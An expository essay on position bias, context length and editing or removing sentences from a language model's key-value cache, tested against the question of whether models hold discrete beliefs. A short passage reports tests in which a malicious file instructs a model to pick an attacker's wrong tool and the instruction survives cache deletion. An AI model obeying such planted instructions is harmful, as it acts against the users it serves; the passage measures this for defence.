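Another paper from 2023, *Lost in the Middle* by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models use information in the middle of a long context less well than information at either end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document with the answer moved to the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and placed that document in five different positions. They then measured the gap between the model's best and worst accuracy across positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Chance alone will usually make accuracy differ between positions, so a gap of two points may reflect very little position bias.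 Gaps were often larger in other languages, for example 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. When the models wrote long reasoning before answering, accuracy was nearly the same at every position.

The text around the fact can matter more than its position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long context and varied the filler around it. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. With the same length of news and encyclopedia prose, it did about equally well in both places. Newer models did better when the filler was solved problems but still had trouble when it was unanswered ones. With 8,000 tokens of unanswered questions as filler, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 100% of problems at the end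 and 68% in the middle. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but an 88-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. Much of the apparent position bias here is probably a distractor effect that is worse in the middle.

Part of the bias may come from the architecture. Take three tokens with values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. In each layer, let every token average all the tokens it may read, and then average the result with its own previous vector, as a rough stand-in for the residual connection. After one layer, the second token holds $0.25v_1+0.75v_2$. After two layers, the last token holds approximately

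$$0.32\,v_1+0.24\,v_2+0.44\,v_3.$$

The first token gets extra weight because the second token, which attended to it earlier, also carries some of its information. The last token gets extra weight from its own residual connection, and the middle token gets the least weight.

Chowdhury's *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) develops an argument of this kind into an exact theory of untrained transformers and calls the effect a "structural inevitability". In its experiments, the middle fell further behind during the first 100 steps of training. The small gaps in GPT-5.2 suggest that later training can undo most of this, and the paper proposes training methods aimed at the problem.

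Salvatore, Wang and Zhang attribute the bias to the tasks models are trained on. In their *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its title with the 2023 paper, training on tasks that required recalling distant information made models favour the start of the context, and training on tasks weighted towards recent information made them favour the end. Training on both produced the U-shaped curve. This is compatible with the architectural explanation, since training could strengthen or weaken a bias that comes from the architecture. The shape of the bias also differs between models and tasks, and according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), accuracy alone cannot separate positional bias from the effects of task difficulty and context length.

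The test of early and late placement in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) does not fit the U-shaped curve well. Li gave Qwen3-4B a file of facts about an invented user and asked for a decision that depended on them. The file came either before the record of the session or after it, directly before the question. The model read the whole text from scratch each time and wrote out its reasoning. With 192 invented users per condition, the model was less accurate when the file came late. The gap in accuracy was close to zero when the file was 2,000 tokens long, 0.09 at 16,000 tokens and 0.16 at 32,000.

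Late placement did not work best, so closeness to the question is not all that matters. According to Li, the model can compute some of an early file's consequences at later tokens during prefill, but it has to work out all of a late file's consequences during reasoning. The growth with length was measured in one small model, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones. Even so, moving a sentence to the end of the context to stop it from influencing other text may lower accuracy without changing the context's content.

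Some models, such as Set-LLM, are built to ignore order. One way to do this is to stop documents from attending to one another and start each at the same position number. Swapping two documents then leaves every key and value unchanged, and attention takes a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. But the model cannot use one document to interpret another while processing it. If the locker sentences were separate documents, the model could not connect "It" in "It opens with code 4471" to the locker during prefill, whichever order they came in.

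All these tests moved text much further than a single deletion does. Removing an eight-token sentence from a long context shifts later text by eight positions without reordering the remaining sentences, so the average effect on a large model should be tiny. The effect may be larger in a short context. For example, deleting "The parcel is in the blue locker" from the four-sentence example puts the next sentence first, a position that many models favour.

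### Varying the length alone

Making a context longer means adding text, which may distract the model. The best an experimenter can do is use filler with as little content as possible and keep the relevant text in the same place relative to the question.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could find all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came directly before the question. Asking the models to repeat the evidence before solving the problem helped, which suggests that the evidence was still accessible.

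Other results are less concerning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that with the maths problem at the end, all nine of their models scored between 86% and 100% as solved problems lengthened the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's score barely changed on average when 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words came before the question. The disagreement may come from the choice of tasks and models, and it means a length penalty measured on one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

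A calculation shows why length might matter at all. Suppose one attention head gives the relevant token a score 8 higher than that of each of $n$ other tokens. Its weight after the softmax is

$$w=\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+n},$$

which is 0.75 for a thousand other tokens, 0.23 for ten thousand and 0.03 for a hundred thousand. A trained model can counter this with larger differences between scores, and the better ones evidently do. The same formula shows how little a single sentence matters in a long context. With ten thousand other tokens, removing eight of them raises the weight by about 0.0001.

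### Matched controls

To separate the effect of losing content from side effects, the experimenter needs a second deletion that has the same side effects but removes nothing relevant. She can place a neutral sentence next to the target and delete it instead. For example, "The lobby has a grey tiled floor" could sit beside the target "The parcel is in the blue locker", since both are eight tokens long. The target comes first in half of the runs and second in the other half, so both sentences have the same average position.

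Suppose she writes 500 contexts with different parcels, lockers and codes, each long enough for the model to make mistakes. In some of them, other sentences hint at the parcel's location. She asks each time which code opens the locker with the parcel, and gets these invented results:

| Context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 |
| Target deleted | 0.50 |
| Neutral sentence deleted | 0.74 |

Deleting the target costs 0.30. Deleting the neutral sentence costs 0.06, although it takes no relevant content away. The part due to content is therefore

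$$(0.80-0.50)-(0.80-0.74)=0.74-0.50=0.24.$$

If the neutral sentence had been a distractor, deleting it might have raised accuracy to 0.84. The content effect would then have been 0.34, larger than the raw difference of 0.30.

The estimate of 0.24 also needs a margin of error. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin is about ±0.06 with 500 contexts and about ±0.18 with 50. Running the same contexts in every condition usually narrows the margin, because differences in difficulty between contexts cancel out.

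This subtraction assumes that the side effects lower the score by the same amount whether or not the target is there. That assumption fails if 0.50 is a floor. If no other sentence hints at the location and there are two codes to choose from, a model without the target can only guess, and shortening the context doesn't make guessing worse. The target's content then accounts for the full 0.30 at the original length.

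She can check this by replacing the target with a second neutral sentence of the same length, which keeps the length and every later position fixed. If the effects are additive, accuracy should be about 0.56, and if it is 0.50, the subtraction was wrong. However, the new sentence may distract the model, as "Computers are useful" did. With an open model, she can instead run the shortened text and keep the later tokens' original position numbers, leaving a gap of eight. This adds no words, but such a gap may not have appeared in the model's training.

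She should also control for order. Four sentences have 24 possible orders, so she can run them all. For 20 documents, she can rotate the list one step at a time, which puts each document in each position once and takes 20 runs. A sentence that depends on an earlier one, such as "It opens with code 4471", has to move with the sentence it refers to. She should look at the spread as well as the average, since a fact that the model uses in half of the orders and ignores in the rest can have the same average effect as one that always helps a little.

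### Are distractible systems without discrete beliefs?

Someone could take all these effects as evidence against separate beliefs:

1. Adding or removing an irrelevant sentence changes a model's answers about other things.
2. If the model's beliefs were discrete, we could add or remove one without affecting the others.
3. So the model has no discrete beliefs.

Step 2 is ambiguous because "affecting" a belief could mean removing it or changing how readily the system uses it. Functional discreteness concerns only removal. If something else distracts Clouseau and he doesn't use his belief about the hotel, he still has that belief.

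People get distracted too. Henry may know that his keys are in the refrigerator but leave the house without them because the phone rings, then remember where they are when the call ends. We wouldn't infer that his belief about the keys and his hearing the phone were a single state. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang also point out that human memory has a U-shaped curve. Someone who remembers the first and last items on a shopping list better than the middle ones may still have learned each item separately.

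Recovery makes Henry's case clear, and models can recover in a similar way. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues added a copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 68% back to 96%, with all the distracting questions still there. This shows that the model could still solve the problem. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had kept the first copy intact, because the second copy gave it the problem again. Kukreja and colleagues' experiment with blocked heads is better evidence on that point because the block added no text.

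Among the first five models that Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the context matched the correct answer to a surrounding problem. The figure was 22% at the end of the context, and they attributed this mostly to coincidence among small whole numbers. The errors in the middle look more like choosing the wrong problem from a set of separate ones than merging several into one, since merging should often produce a number that belongs to none of them. However, some of the filler included its answers, so the models may simply have copied a number.

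The existence of distractor effects doesn't show that a model's beliefs are discrete, because overlapping storage also produces interference, as with the two facts stored along overlapping directions in a vector. Both accounts predict that similar text will interfere more than unrelated text.

### Results that would count against discreteness

A stronger case against discreteness would need a loss that depends on the particular content deleted and that a careful reader would not expect. Imagine two models that have read the locker text. The experimenter deletes one sentence at a time, subtracts the effect of the neutral deletion and averages over orders. The table shows invented drops in accuracy:

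| Sentence deleted | Model A: blue locker's code | Model A: closing time | Model B: blue locker's code | Model B: closing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue locker's code | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| The closing time | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Deleting either fact leaves Model A's knowledge of the other intact. In Model B, deleting either fact also removes much of the other, although neither implies the other. Because the neutral deletion has the same length and position, neither shortening nor shifting explains the difference. Distraction could explain it only if each sentence helped the model answer questions about the other, which would mean the two are hardly independent.

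One pair of sentences would not be enough, because pseudo-words easily change individual answers. The experimenter could delete 19 different neutral sentences, one per run, and record how far the closing-time answer moves each time. If deleting the code moves it further than all 19 do, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 20. The experimenter would then repeat the test with other facts and other wordings. If the loss appears with one phrasing but not another, it probably comes from the phrasing.

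She should also give Model B a chance to recover by asking the question again at the end of the context, letting the model reason at length, or telling it to quote the relevant sentence before answering. If it then gives the right closing time, the information was available and the model had failed to access it. If it still fails while the sentence "The office closes at six" is in the context, that is a serious problem for discreteness. Blended answers would also be a serious problem. If the model can reliably copy four-digit numbers in other contexts but gives the blue locker's code as 4402, half of one code and half of the other, it has mixed two facts in a way that distraction alone doesn't explain.

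The model builds a new cache after every deletion from the text, so even Model B's pattern would show only that the model does not read the two facts independently. A model could read facts together and still store them separately, or the reverse, so testing how it stores them requires changing the cache itself.

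## Removing a sentence from the cache after later text has been read

To find out how a model stores what it has read, an experimenter can let it process the whole context once and then edit the cache. With the locker text, she removes "The blue locker opens with code 4471" after the model has read all four sentences. The model computed the entries for the red locker and the closing time while it could still attend to that sentence. Removal methods differ mainly in what they do with those later entries.

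### Three operations on the cache

Masking leaves the cache unchanged but gives the sentence's eight positions zero attention weight while the model reads the question and writes its answer, in the same way that causal masking hides later tokens. Delete-and-shift discards the eight entries and rotates the keys of all later entries back by eight positions. Recomputation keeps the entries before the sentence and runs prefill again on everything after it.

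| Operation | Entries of the removed sentence | Contents of later entries | Positions of later entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | in memory, but out of reach | computed with the sentence | unchanged |
| Delete-and-shift | gone | computed with the sentence | eight lower |
| Recomputation | gone | computed without the sentence | eight lower |

Masking and recomputation both make the sentence's own entries unavailable. If the model still gives the code after masking but not after recomputation, the later entries must have carried it.

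In some recent models, masking and delete-and-shift cannot remove everything. A hybrid model combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep one running state for the whole text and have no entry for each token. Suppose the state after each token is 0.9 times the previous state plus the new token's vector. After three tokens it is

$$0.81\,x_1+0.9\,x_2+x_3,$$

and there is no entry for $x_1$ to mask or discard. In a real model the update is more complicated, so nobody could simply subtract the first term. According to Li, moving cached text into a new context in the hybrid model Falcon-H1 requires running the recurrent layers over that text again. When Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, masked records in the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, they blocked access only in its attention layers and left the recurrent states in place. If such a model remembers a masked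 sentence, its recurrent state may be the reason. DeepSeek-V4 poses a related problem because its cache merges several tokens into one entry, so an editor can only remove a whole block.

### A changed field and an unchanged decision

In a June 2026 preprint from the company Pine AI, Li tested the edit that takes the least computation, updating one fact in the cache and leaving everything after it unchanged. One prompt sets up a customer-service session in which the user's account role is verified administrator. A later rule requires the agent to carry out a verified administrator's requests but pass a suspended user's requests to another team. Thirty neutral rules, a list of tools and a request for a $40 refund follow, and the model has to name the next action. Changing the role to "suspended" changes the correct action. The role takes up two of about 958 tokens.

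Li compared four caches. The first came from the old prompt and the second from the new one. In the third, only the role's own entries had the new value and the rest came from the old prompt. In the fourth, the model also recomputed everything after the role. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the new action over the old one, the share of the change that an edited cache reproduces is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{edited}}-m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}}.$$

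On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only the field's own cache entries gave a recovery of −0.028, which is close to zero. The model still acted on the old value even though the new one was in its cache. Recomputing everything after the field gave a recovery of 1.0.

Li's explanation is that the model applied the rule to the role during prefill and stored the verdict in later entries, so the final token reads the verdict instead of working it out again. To test whether the later entries just contain copies of the role, Li ran a control that kept the role the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the verdict. Moving the later entries from one run into the other transferred the verdict, with a recovery between 0.998 and 1.009 on three models. Moving the entries of the changed word itself gave a recovery between −0.007 and 0.007. Copies of the role cannot explain this, because the role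 was the same in both runs.

Most of the verdict was in a few of the later positions. Li ranked these positions by how much each one alone changed the decision. Moving the top eight together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of it, whereas moving eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In one prompt Li examined, the strongest positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the words of the instruction just before the answer. Li compares this with earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that a model writing verse had stored its planned rhyme on a line-break token. A full stop has little meaning of its own and comes after the rest of the sentence, which may make it a convenient place to store a summary.

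The experiment ranked positions by the same effect it then measured, so the results show how concentrated the verdict was, but not that the top eight positions could have been identified beforehand. The verdict was less concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered about half of the decision, compared with about 0.95 for the top eight. That replication used only 18 prompts per model.

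### A false conclusion in the cache

Li then gave the model an inconsistent cache. The role and everything before it stayed intact, but all later entries came from a run with the opposite verdict. The model gave the verdict from that run, with a recovery between 0.98 and 1.02 on three models. Replacing just the top eight positions was usually enough to reverse the decision.

This is stronger evidence that the activations carry the information than the steering experiments, in which researchers added a vector that text might never produce. Here each half of the cache came from an ordinary prompt, although no single prompt would produce both halves. A reader of the text would predict a different answer from a reader of the cache, and the model gave the answer in the cache.

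The result is compatible with discrete beliefs, even though the model kept acting on a fact that was no longer in the cache. People do the same. Someone who once read a bad review may avoid a restaurant for years after forgetting the review. We would say that she has lost one belief and kept another that she inferred from it. Clouseau could likewise forget about the morning train and remain convinced that the butler lied. Li's model seems to store the role and the verdict in different places, and someone can change either one without the other, so at least this pair of contents meets the requirement for functional discreteness. Deleting a sentence's entries will therefore not delete the conclusions the model has already drawn from it.

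### Lookups and written reasoning

Li reports in the abstract that the field's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision, but that figure is for smaller models that draw a conclusion and answer at once. The entries matter much more in other cases. When the question only asked for an attribute that the context stated almost word for word, replacing the attribute's own entries recovered between 0.25 and 0.63. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the changed fact's own entries recovered 0.55 when the fact was in a long file about the user, even though the decision required applying a rule.

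Written reasoning makes a larger difference. On Qwen3-8B, editing only the field's entries never produced the right action when the model answered directly, but always did when the model reasoned first. The later entries still held the old verdict in both cases. In one run, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the edited cache, compared with 249 when it read the new prompt from scratch. It had apparently gone back to the role and worked out the action again. In a separate test with facts about a user, the same edit worked in 92% of cases on Qwen3-1.7B and in 98% to 100% on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

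These results come from small numbers of tasks (the comparison of editing methods on Qwen3-8B used eight), but the difference between 0 and 1 is too large to be due to chance. Because of this difference, a recovery of zero in the direct-answer test shows only that the model did not use the role when it answered, not that it had lost the role or was unable to use it. Clark's test has the same limit. Anyone who masks a sentence should therefore test the model both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. If the answer survives masking in the first case but not the second, the model probably had a stored conclusion but could not reconstruct the reasons for it.

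### Two numbers under one key

Li and colleagues built a test in which the removed and remaining text are as similar as possible. They hid two sentences in long essays, each of the form "One of the special magic numbers for *key* is: *value*", with the same random string as the key but different values. After the model had read everything, they removed the earlier sentence and asked for the number or numbers belonging to the key. Only the later value was correct. The scores below are the share of exactly right answers from Llama-3.1-8B at three context lengths, with 100 examples per length in the main experiment.

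| Method | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing everything after the sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete-and-shift | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Recomputing the next 15% of the later text | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| KVEraser (a learned replacement) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Delete-and-shift fails almost every time. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers often contained the right number together with others that matched neither sentence. This suggests that the model did not remember the deleted number. Instead, the cache entries of the second sentence may have recorded that it was one of several sentences with the same key, which would lead the model to list several numbers and make up the missing ones.

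More natural tests give clearer signs of surviving content. Li and colleagues inserted misleading passages into documents and kept only the cases in which the passage made Qwen3-8B answer a question wrongly. After delete-and-shift, the model still answered 329 of 822 questions wrongly, and it used the deleted passage in 51% of those failures, or about one in five of all the questions. In another test, a malicious file contained an instruction to choose a particular wrong tool. After delete-and-shift had removed the file's entries, the model still chose that tool in about 53 of 100 cases.

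KVEraser, Li and colleagues' own method, keeps all later entries and their positions. It replaces the deleted sentence's entries with ones that a small trained add-on to the model computes from the sentence and the text before it. Li and colleagues trained the add-on until the main model, reading the altered cache, gave the same continuation as it would for the text without the sentence. They used about 80,000 training examples from Wikipedia and 11,500 from specific tasks. On the tool test, KVEraser reduced the failures from 72 in 100 to 14, and in all 14 the model still chose the attacker's tool. As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time per answer rose by 30% with KVEraser and 17.6-fold with recomputation.

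The replacement entries offset what later entries retain of the erased sentence. In the three-token example from the first section, a fourth token still received $0.1\,v_1$ through token 3 after token 1's entry had gone. If the fourth token also puts a weight of 0.2 on the replacement entry, that entry can cancel the leftover by supplying $-0.5\,v_1$, but the leftover remains in token 3's entry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method reproduces the behaviour of an erased context and not its cache. This may be enough for an engineer, but it makes the method a poor tool for testing beliefs, because the add-on learned to make the model behave as if the sentence had never been there, whatever the later entries contain.

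### Repairing two per cent of the later text

If the later entries cause the problem, recomputing the right ones should fix it. Yu and colleagues tested this on 96 cases of the same two-number task with five models of very different sizes. Delete-and-shift alone gave between 0% and 69% correct answers. Recomputing 2% of the later text after delete-and-shift raised this to between 89.6% and 100%.

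Which tokens were recomputed mattered more than how many. Yu and colleagues scored each later token by how closely its embedding matched a word of the question. On Qwen3-8B, recomputing the 2% of tokens with the highest individual scores gave the right answer 7% of the time. Recomputing the same number of tokens in the best single stretch of text raised accuracy to 75%, and choosing whole sentences and paragraphs that scored well raised it to 90%. With randomly chosen sentences, accuracy was 2%. The question and the surviving sentence both contain the key, so the method probably selects that sentence nearly every time. The important damage was in the cache entries of the one sentence whose meaning depended on the deleted one.

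This also helps explain why delete-and-shift failed. The repaired cache worked with the same shifted positions as the unrepaired one, so the shift cannot be the main reason for the failure.

A 2% repair doesn't restore the cache in general. Yu and colleagues choose which tokens to recompute for one question, and the next question may need others. The recomputed tokens can also attend to earlier entries that still hold traces of the deleted text. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain deleted information, and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that confidential data is gone.

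What remains in the cache after a deletion often has little effect on the model's answers. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues inserted an irrelevant passage into documents from four question-answering benchmarks, then deleted it from the cache after the model had read the documents. Llama-3.3-70B answered 54.7% of the questions correctly after delete-and-shift and 57.0% after reading the clean document from scratch. Qwen3-30B answered 41.7% and 43.3% correctly. Li and colleagues found much larger effects with similar documents because they kept only passages that had already misled the model. Deleted text seems to affect answers mainly when it bears on the question, as it will when an experimenter is testing beliefs.

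### Rebuilt entries or moved positions

Zhou and colleagues measured how much a masked record still contributes through later cache entries. They used 600 cases from a benchmark about facts that change, giving the model the old facts first and the updates afterwards. One history says that Abe Sapien's creator is Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is now Pixar, while the answer to the same question about the earlier records is Dark Horse Comics. They removed the old record about the creator and asked both questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference.

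| Model | Question about | Full access | Old record masked | Old record deleted, rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | present | 81.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | past | 88.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | present | 44.2 | 63.9 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | past | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | present | 81.8 | 83.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | past | 97.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 |

Zhou and colleagues want a memory that can answer both questions, so they count the drop from 82.3% to 41.3% as a loss. For someone who wants to remove a sentence, it is the right result, because a careful reader of the shortened text couldn't tell who used to be the creator. The 82.3% is more surprising, because the model could still follow a link that often after losing access to the record that stated it. In 520 of the 600 cases the answer, such as "Dark Horse Comics", was still somewhere in the remaining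 text, and almost all of the drop occurred in those cases. Recomputation had removed the link to the name, although the name was still in the text. The link may well have been in the entries for the sentence about Mignola's employer, which the model read just after learning that he was the creator.

Some of the old facts are true, and the model may know them from its weights, which probably accounts for part of the remaining 41.3%. This knowledge can't explain the gap between masking and recomputation, because Zhou and colleagues also found that gap among questions the model got wrong without any history.

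Recomputation changes the contents of the later entries and also moves them, and either could cause the drop. Zhou and colleagues separated the two with a pair of extra operations. The first keeps every position fixed and rebuilds the later entries with the old record hidden. The second is delete-and-shift, which moves the later entries and keeps their contents. With masking and ordinary recomputation, this makes a complete set of four. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the questions about the past:

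| Contents of later entries | Original positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Computed with the old record | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Computed without it | 44.8% | 41.3% |

On questions about the past, shifting the entries changed the score very little, while rebuilding them lowered it by about 40 points. The other two models showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in Llama-3.2-3B. On questions about the present, rebuilding raised Qwen3-32B's score from 84.2% to 95.7% on the first wording of each question, while shifting lowered it slightly to 82.5%. Traces of the old record therefore helped the models answer questions about the past but interfered with their answers about the present.

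### The unit that left with the number

The same paper shows that deleting a record from the cache can also remove information the model still needs. Suppose one record says "Duration = 12 hours" and a later one says "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". Someone who wants the model to forget the old duration might remove the first record. But the current answer is 18 hours, and only the first record gives the unit.

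Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 60 such cases. It gave a complete answer in all 60 when they masked only the old number, in 36 when they masked the whole record, and in 3 when they deleted the record and recomputed the rest. Since masking the whole record left the unit available more often than recomputing did, information about the unit had evidently reached some later cache entries, though not reliably. The Qwen3 models that lost the unit often left it out or wrote only "units".

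Masking also had side effects unrelated to lost content. Two Gemma models kept writing until they hit the length limit in 117 of 120 answers, and in 103 of those they had already given the full correct quantity. In a longer test with histories of 39,000 to 80,000 tokens, masking outdated records lowered Qwen3.8-27B's complete answers from 90.1% to 80.4%. Most of the lost answers ran out of space while the model repeatedly searched the records, and 27 of them mentioned the right answer along the way. Recomputing the history without the old records raised the score to 95.2%. Masking makes an entry unavailable but leaves the references to it in place, and some models seem to keep searching for the masked entry.

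Masking an old record can increase a model's preference for the new answer over the old one while making the new answer less likely. Zhou and colleagues measured this preference as the margin $\log p(\text{new})-\log p(\text{old})$ in eight models. Masking the old record raised the margin in all eight, but the average probability of the new answer fell in seven, and six gave fewer complete answers. For example, if the probability of the new answer, "18 hours", falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and that of the old answer, "12 hours", falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the margin rises from 1.6 to 6.9. An experimenter should therefore read what the model writes and record the probability of each answer separately, rather than check only which answer the model prefers.

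Other sentences can depend on a cached record in less obvious ways. Zhou and colleagues used stories in which people carry objects around, and masked every movement except each person's last. The earlier movements are not needed to locate the people now, but they are needed to locate an object that someone dropped on the way. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about where objects had been fell from 40% to 15%, but was 39% when the mask spared the movements needed to answer them. A sentence that states one proposition may support several others, and deleting it from the cache removes support that the model has not yet used.

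### Telling a model to forget

The simplest way to remove a sentence is to tell the model to ignore it, which leaves every cache entry in place. Li and colleagues cite *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that this is unreliable, and their own results support that. On the two-number test, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 5% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 51% at 32,000. Qwen3-8B got worse as the context grew, increasingly giving both numbers. With the misleading passages, the instruction failed on 625 of 822 questions, and the model based most of those wrong answers on the passage it should have ignored.

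The instruction itself may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues quoted the deleted sentence to identify it, which put a new copy directly before the question. In the tool test, they did not quote the malicious file, and the instruction failed in 38 of 100 cases, about half as often as delete-and-shift did.

Correcting a value works better than asking the model to forget. Li added one line near the end of the prompt saying that the role had just changed to suspended and that this overrode any earlier value. Qwen3-8B then chose the right action in all eight tasks, although every earlier cache entry still reflected the old role. Stating only the new value worked about equally well. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and evaluate again worked less well, with a probability of 0.81 for the right action.

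Contradicting or correcting a sentence revises a belief without removing it. Telling a model to forget the sentence doesn't remove it either, and people can't forget on instruction. Someone told to forget where his keys are may act as though he doesn't know, but he still knows. A model that obeys perfectly will behave as if it had never read the sentence, but the sentence's entries will still be in the cache for the next question.

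### What a sentence's own entries carry

With everything available, Qwen3-32B answered 97.0% of the questions about the past correctly. Masking the old record lowered this to 82.3%, and also rebuilding the later entries at the same positions lowered it to 44.8%. Roughly 15 points therefore depended on the record's own entries, and another 37 on information from the record stored in later entries. The 15-point estimate is probably too low, because the model may use the later entries only when the record is unavailable, as in the Clouseau case.

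A sentence's own cache entries hold its details, such as a number, a unit or a wording that nothing later has used. The model uses these entries when it looks up a stated fact or reasons again from the beginning. Removing them removes those details unless later entries also hold them. Conclusions the model has already drawn from the sentence are in later entries, often in a few of them, so they remain after the sentence's entries are removed. An engineer can prevent this by having the model process each sentence in a separate block, but then the model cannot connect the sentences until it reads the question.

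Anyone with an open model can test this on the locker text by letting the model read all four sentences and then masking "The parcel is in the blue locker". The remaining sentences give two codes without showing which one opens the parcel's locker. If the model joined the sentences while reading, the cache entries for the second "locker" or the full stop after 4471 may still mark that locker as the parcel's, and the model will answer 4471 more often than 9902. Recomputing the cache without the masked sentence should make the two answers equally common, apart from any bias towards the first code. Masking the full stop as well might have the same effect, but it would be a clean deletion only if that entry holds nothing else the model needs.

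## Testing whether the activations hold facts separately

Masking a sentence shows where the cache holds information, and so does recomputing the cache without that sentence, but neither method shows whether two facts can change independently once attention has mixed them. One version of the argument for the activations claims that this mixing leaves the model with no separate facts. If so, altering the vectors that carry one fact should also damage the model's answers about others. Researchers have tested this by copying activations from one context into another.

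### Swapping one fact between two contexts

Take two contexts with two lockers each:

> The blue locker opens with code 4471. The red locker opens with code 9902.

> The green locker opens with code 3158. The white locker opens with code 6027.

An experimenter runs the model on two texts and records the activations. In the first text, the blue locker's code is 4471 and the red locker's is 9902. In the second, the blue locker's code is 3158. She then replaces the activations at "4471" in the first run, at every layer, with those at "3158" from the second, leaves the rest unchanged, and asks for the code of each locker. If the activations at each code hold that code separately, the model should now answer 3158 for the blue locker and still answer 9902 for the red one. If the two facts are blended, the answer for the red locker should get worse too.

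After the swap, she keeps the second sentence's cache entries as the model computed them with 4471 in the context, instead of recomputing them. The experiment therefore tests how the finished cache stores the facts.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, swapped activations between contexts in LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. Each of the 100 contexts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city each person lived in, the model had to take the country from the context and the capital from its weights. Suppose another context placed Carol in the capital of Peru. When the activations for "Peru" replaced those for "France", the model answered Lima for Alice and still answered Bangkok for Bob. When the activations for "Carol" and "Peru" replaced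 those for "Alice" and "France", the model answered Lima for Carol but lost the fact about Alice, spreading its probability for her about evenly over the candidate answers.

Li's field edits had no such effect when the model answered directly, but that answer depended on a stored verdict, whereas a question about Alice's city needs only a lookup. Even in this simple case, Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after each name also carried part of the information the model needed, so they moved two tokens per name.

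### The vectors that pair a locker with its code

A model that represents two lockers and two codes must also keep track of which code belongs to which locker. Researchers call this pairing of an entity with its attribute *binding*. Chalmers makes a similar point about reading a system's concepts, since *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

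According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model attaches the same mark, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. To answer a question, it looks for the attribute with the same mark as the entity in the question. They proposed that the mark is a vector added to the content,

$$\Gamma(a,k)=f(a)+b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ represents the attribute and $b(k)$ marks the $k$-th pair. Suppose that $f(4471)=(2,5)$ and $f(9902)=(4,1)$, and that the marks are $b(1)=(1,0)$ and $b(2)=(0,1)$. The cache then holds $(3,5)$ and $(4,2)$. The difference between the marks is $b(2)-b(1)=(-1,1)$. Adding it to the first vector and subtracting it from the second gives $(2,6)$ and $(5,1)$, which are 4471 with the second mark and 9902 with the first. Both codes are still there, but each now belongs to the other locker.

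The experimenters estimated this difference from 500 samples and swapped the marks in real activations. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original text, so a score near zero means the model switched the pairs.

| Marks exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
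| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging both sets of marks restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The researchers could also erase the pairing by subtracting the difference between the two marks from the activations for the second name and country. Both pairs then had the same mark, and accuracy fell to chance. A model can therefore keep the parts of a fact but lose the link between them, much as a person can remember that one friend moved to France and another to Thailand but not which friend moved where.

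The marks carried over to other subjects. With three pairs in the context, marks taken from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Marks from a task about fruit gave 0.80, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and those from short biographies gave only 0.47. So the model seems to use much the same vector for "second pair" whatever the pair is about.

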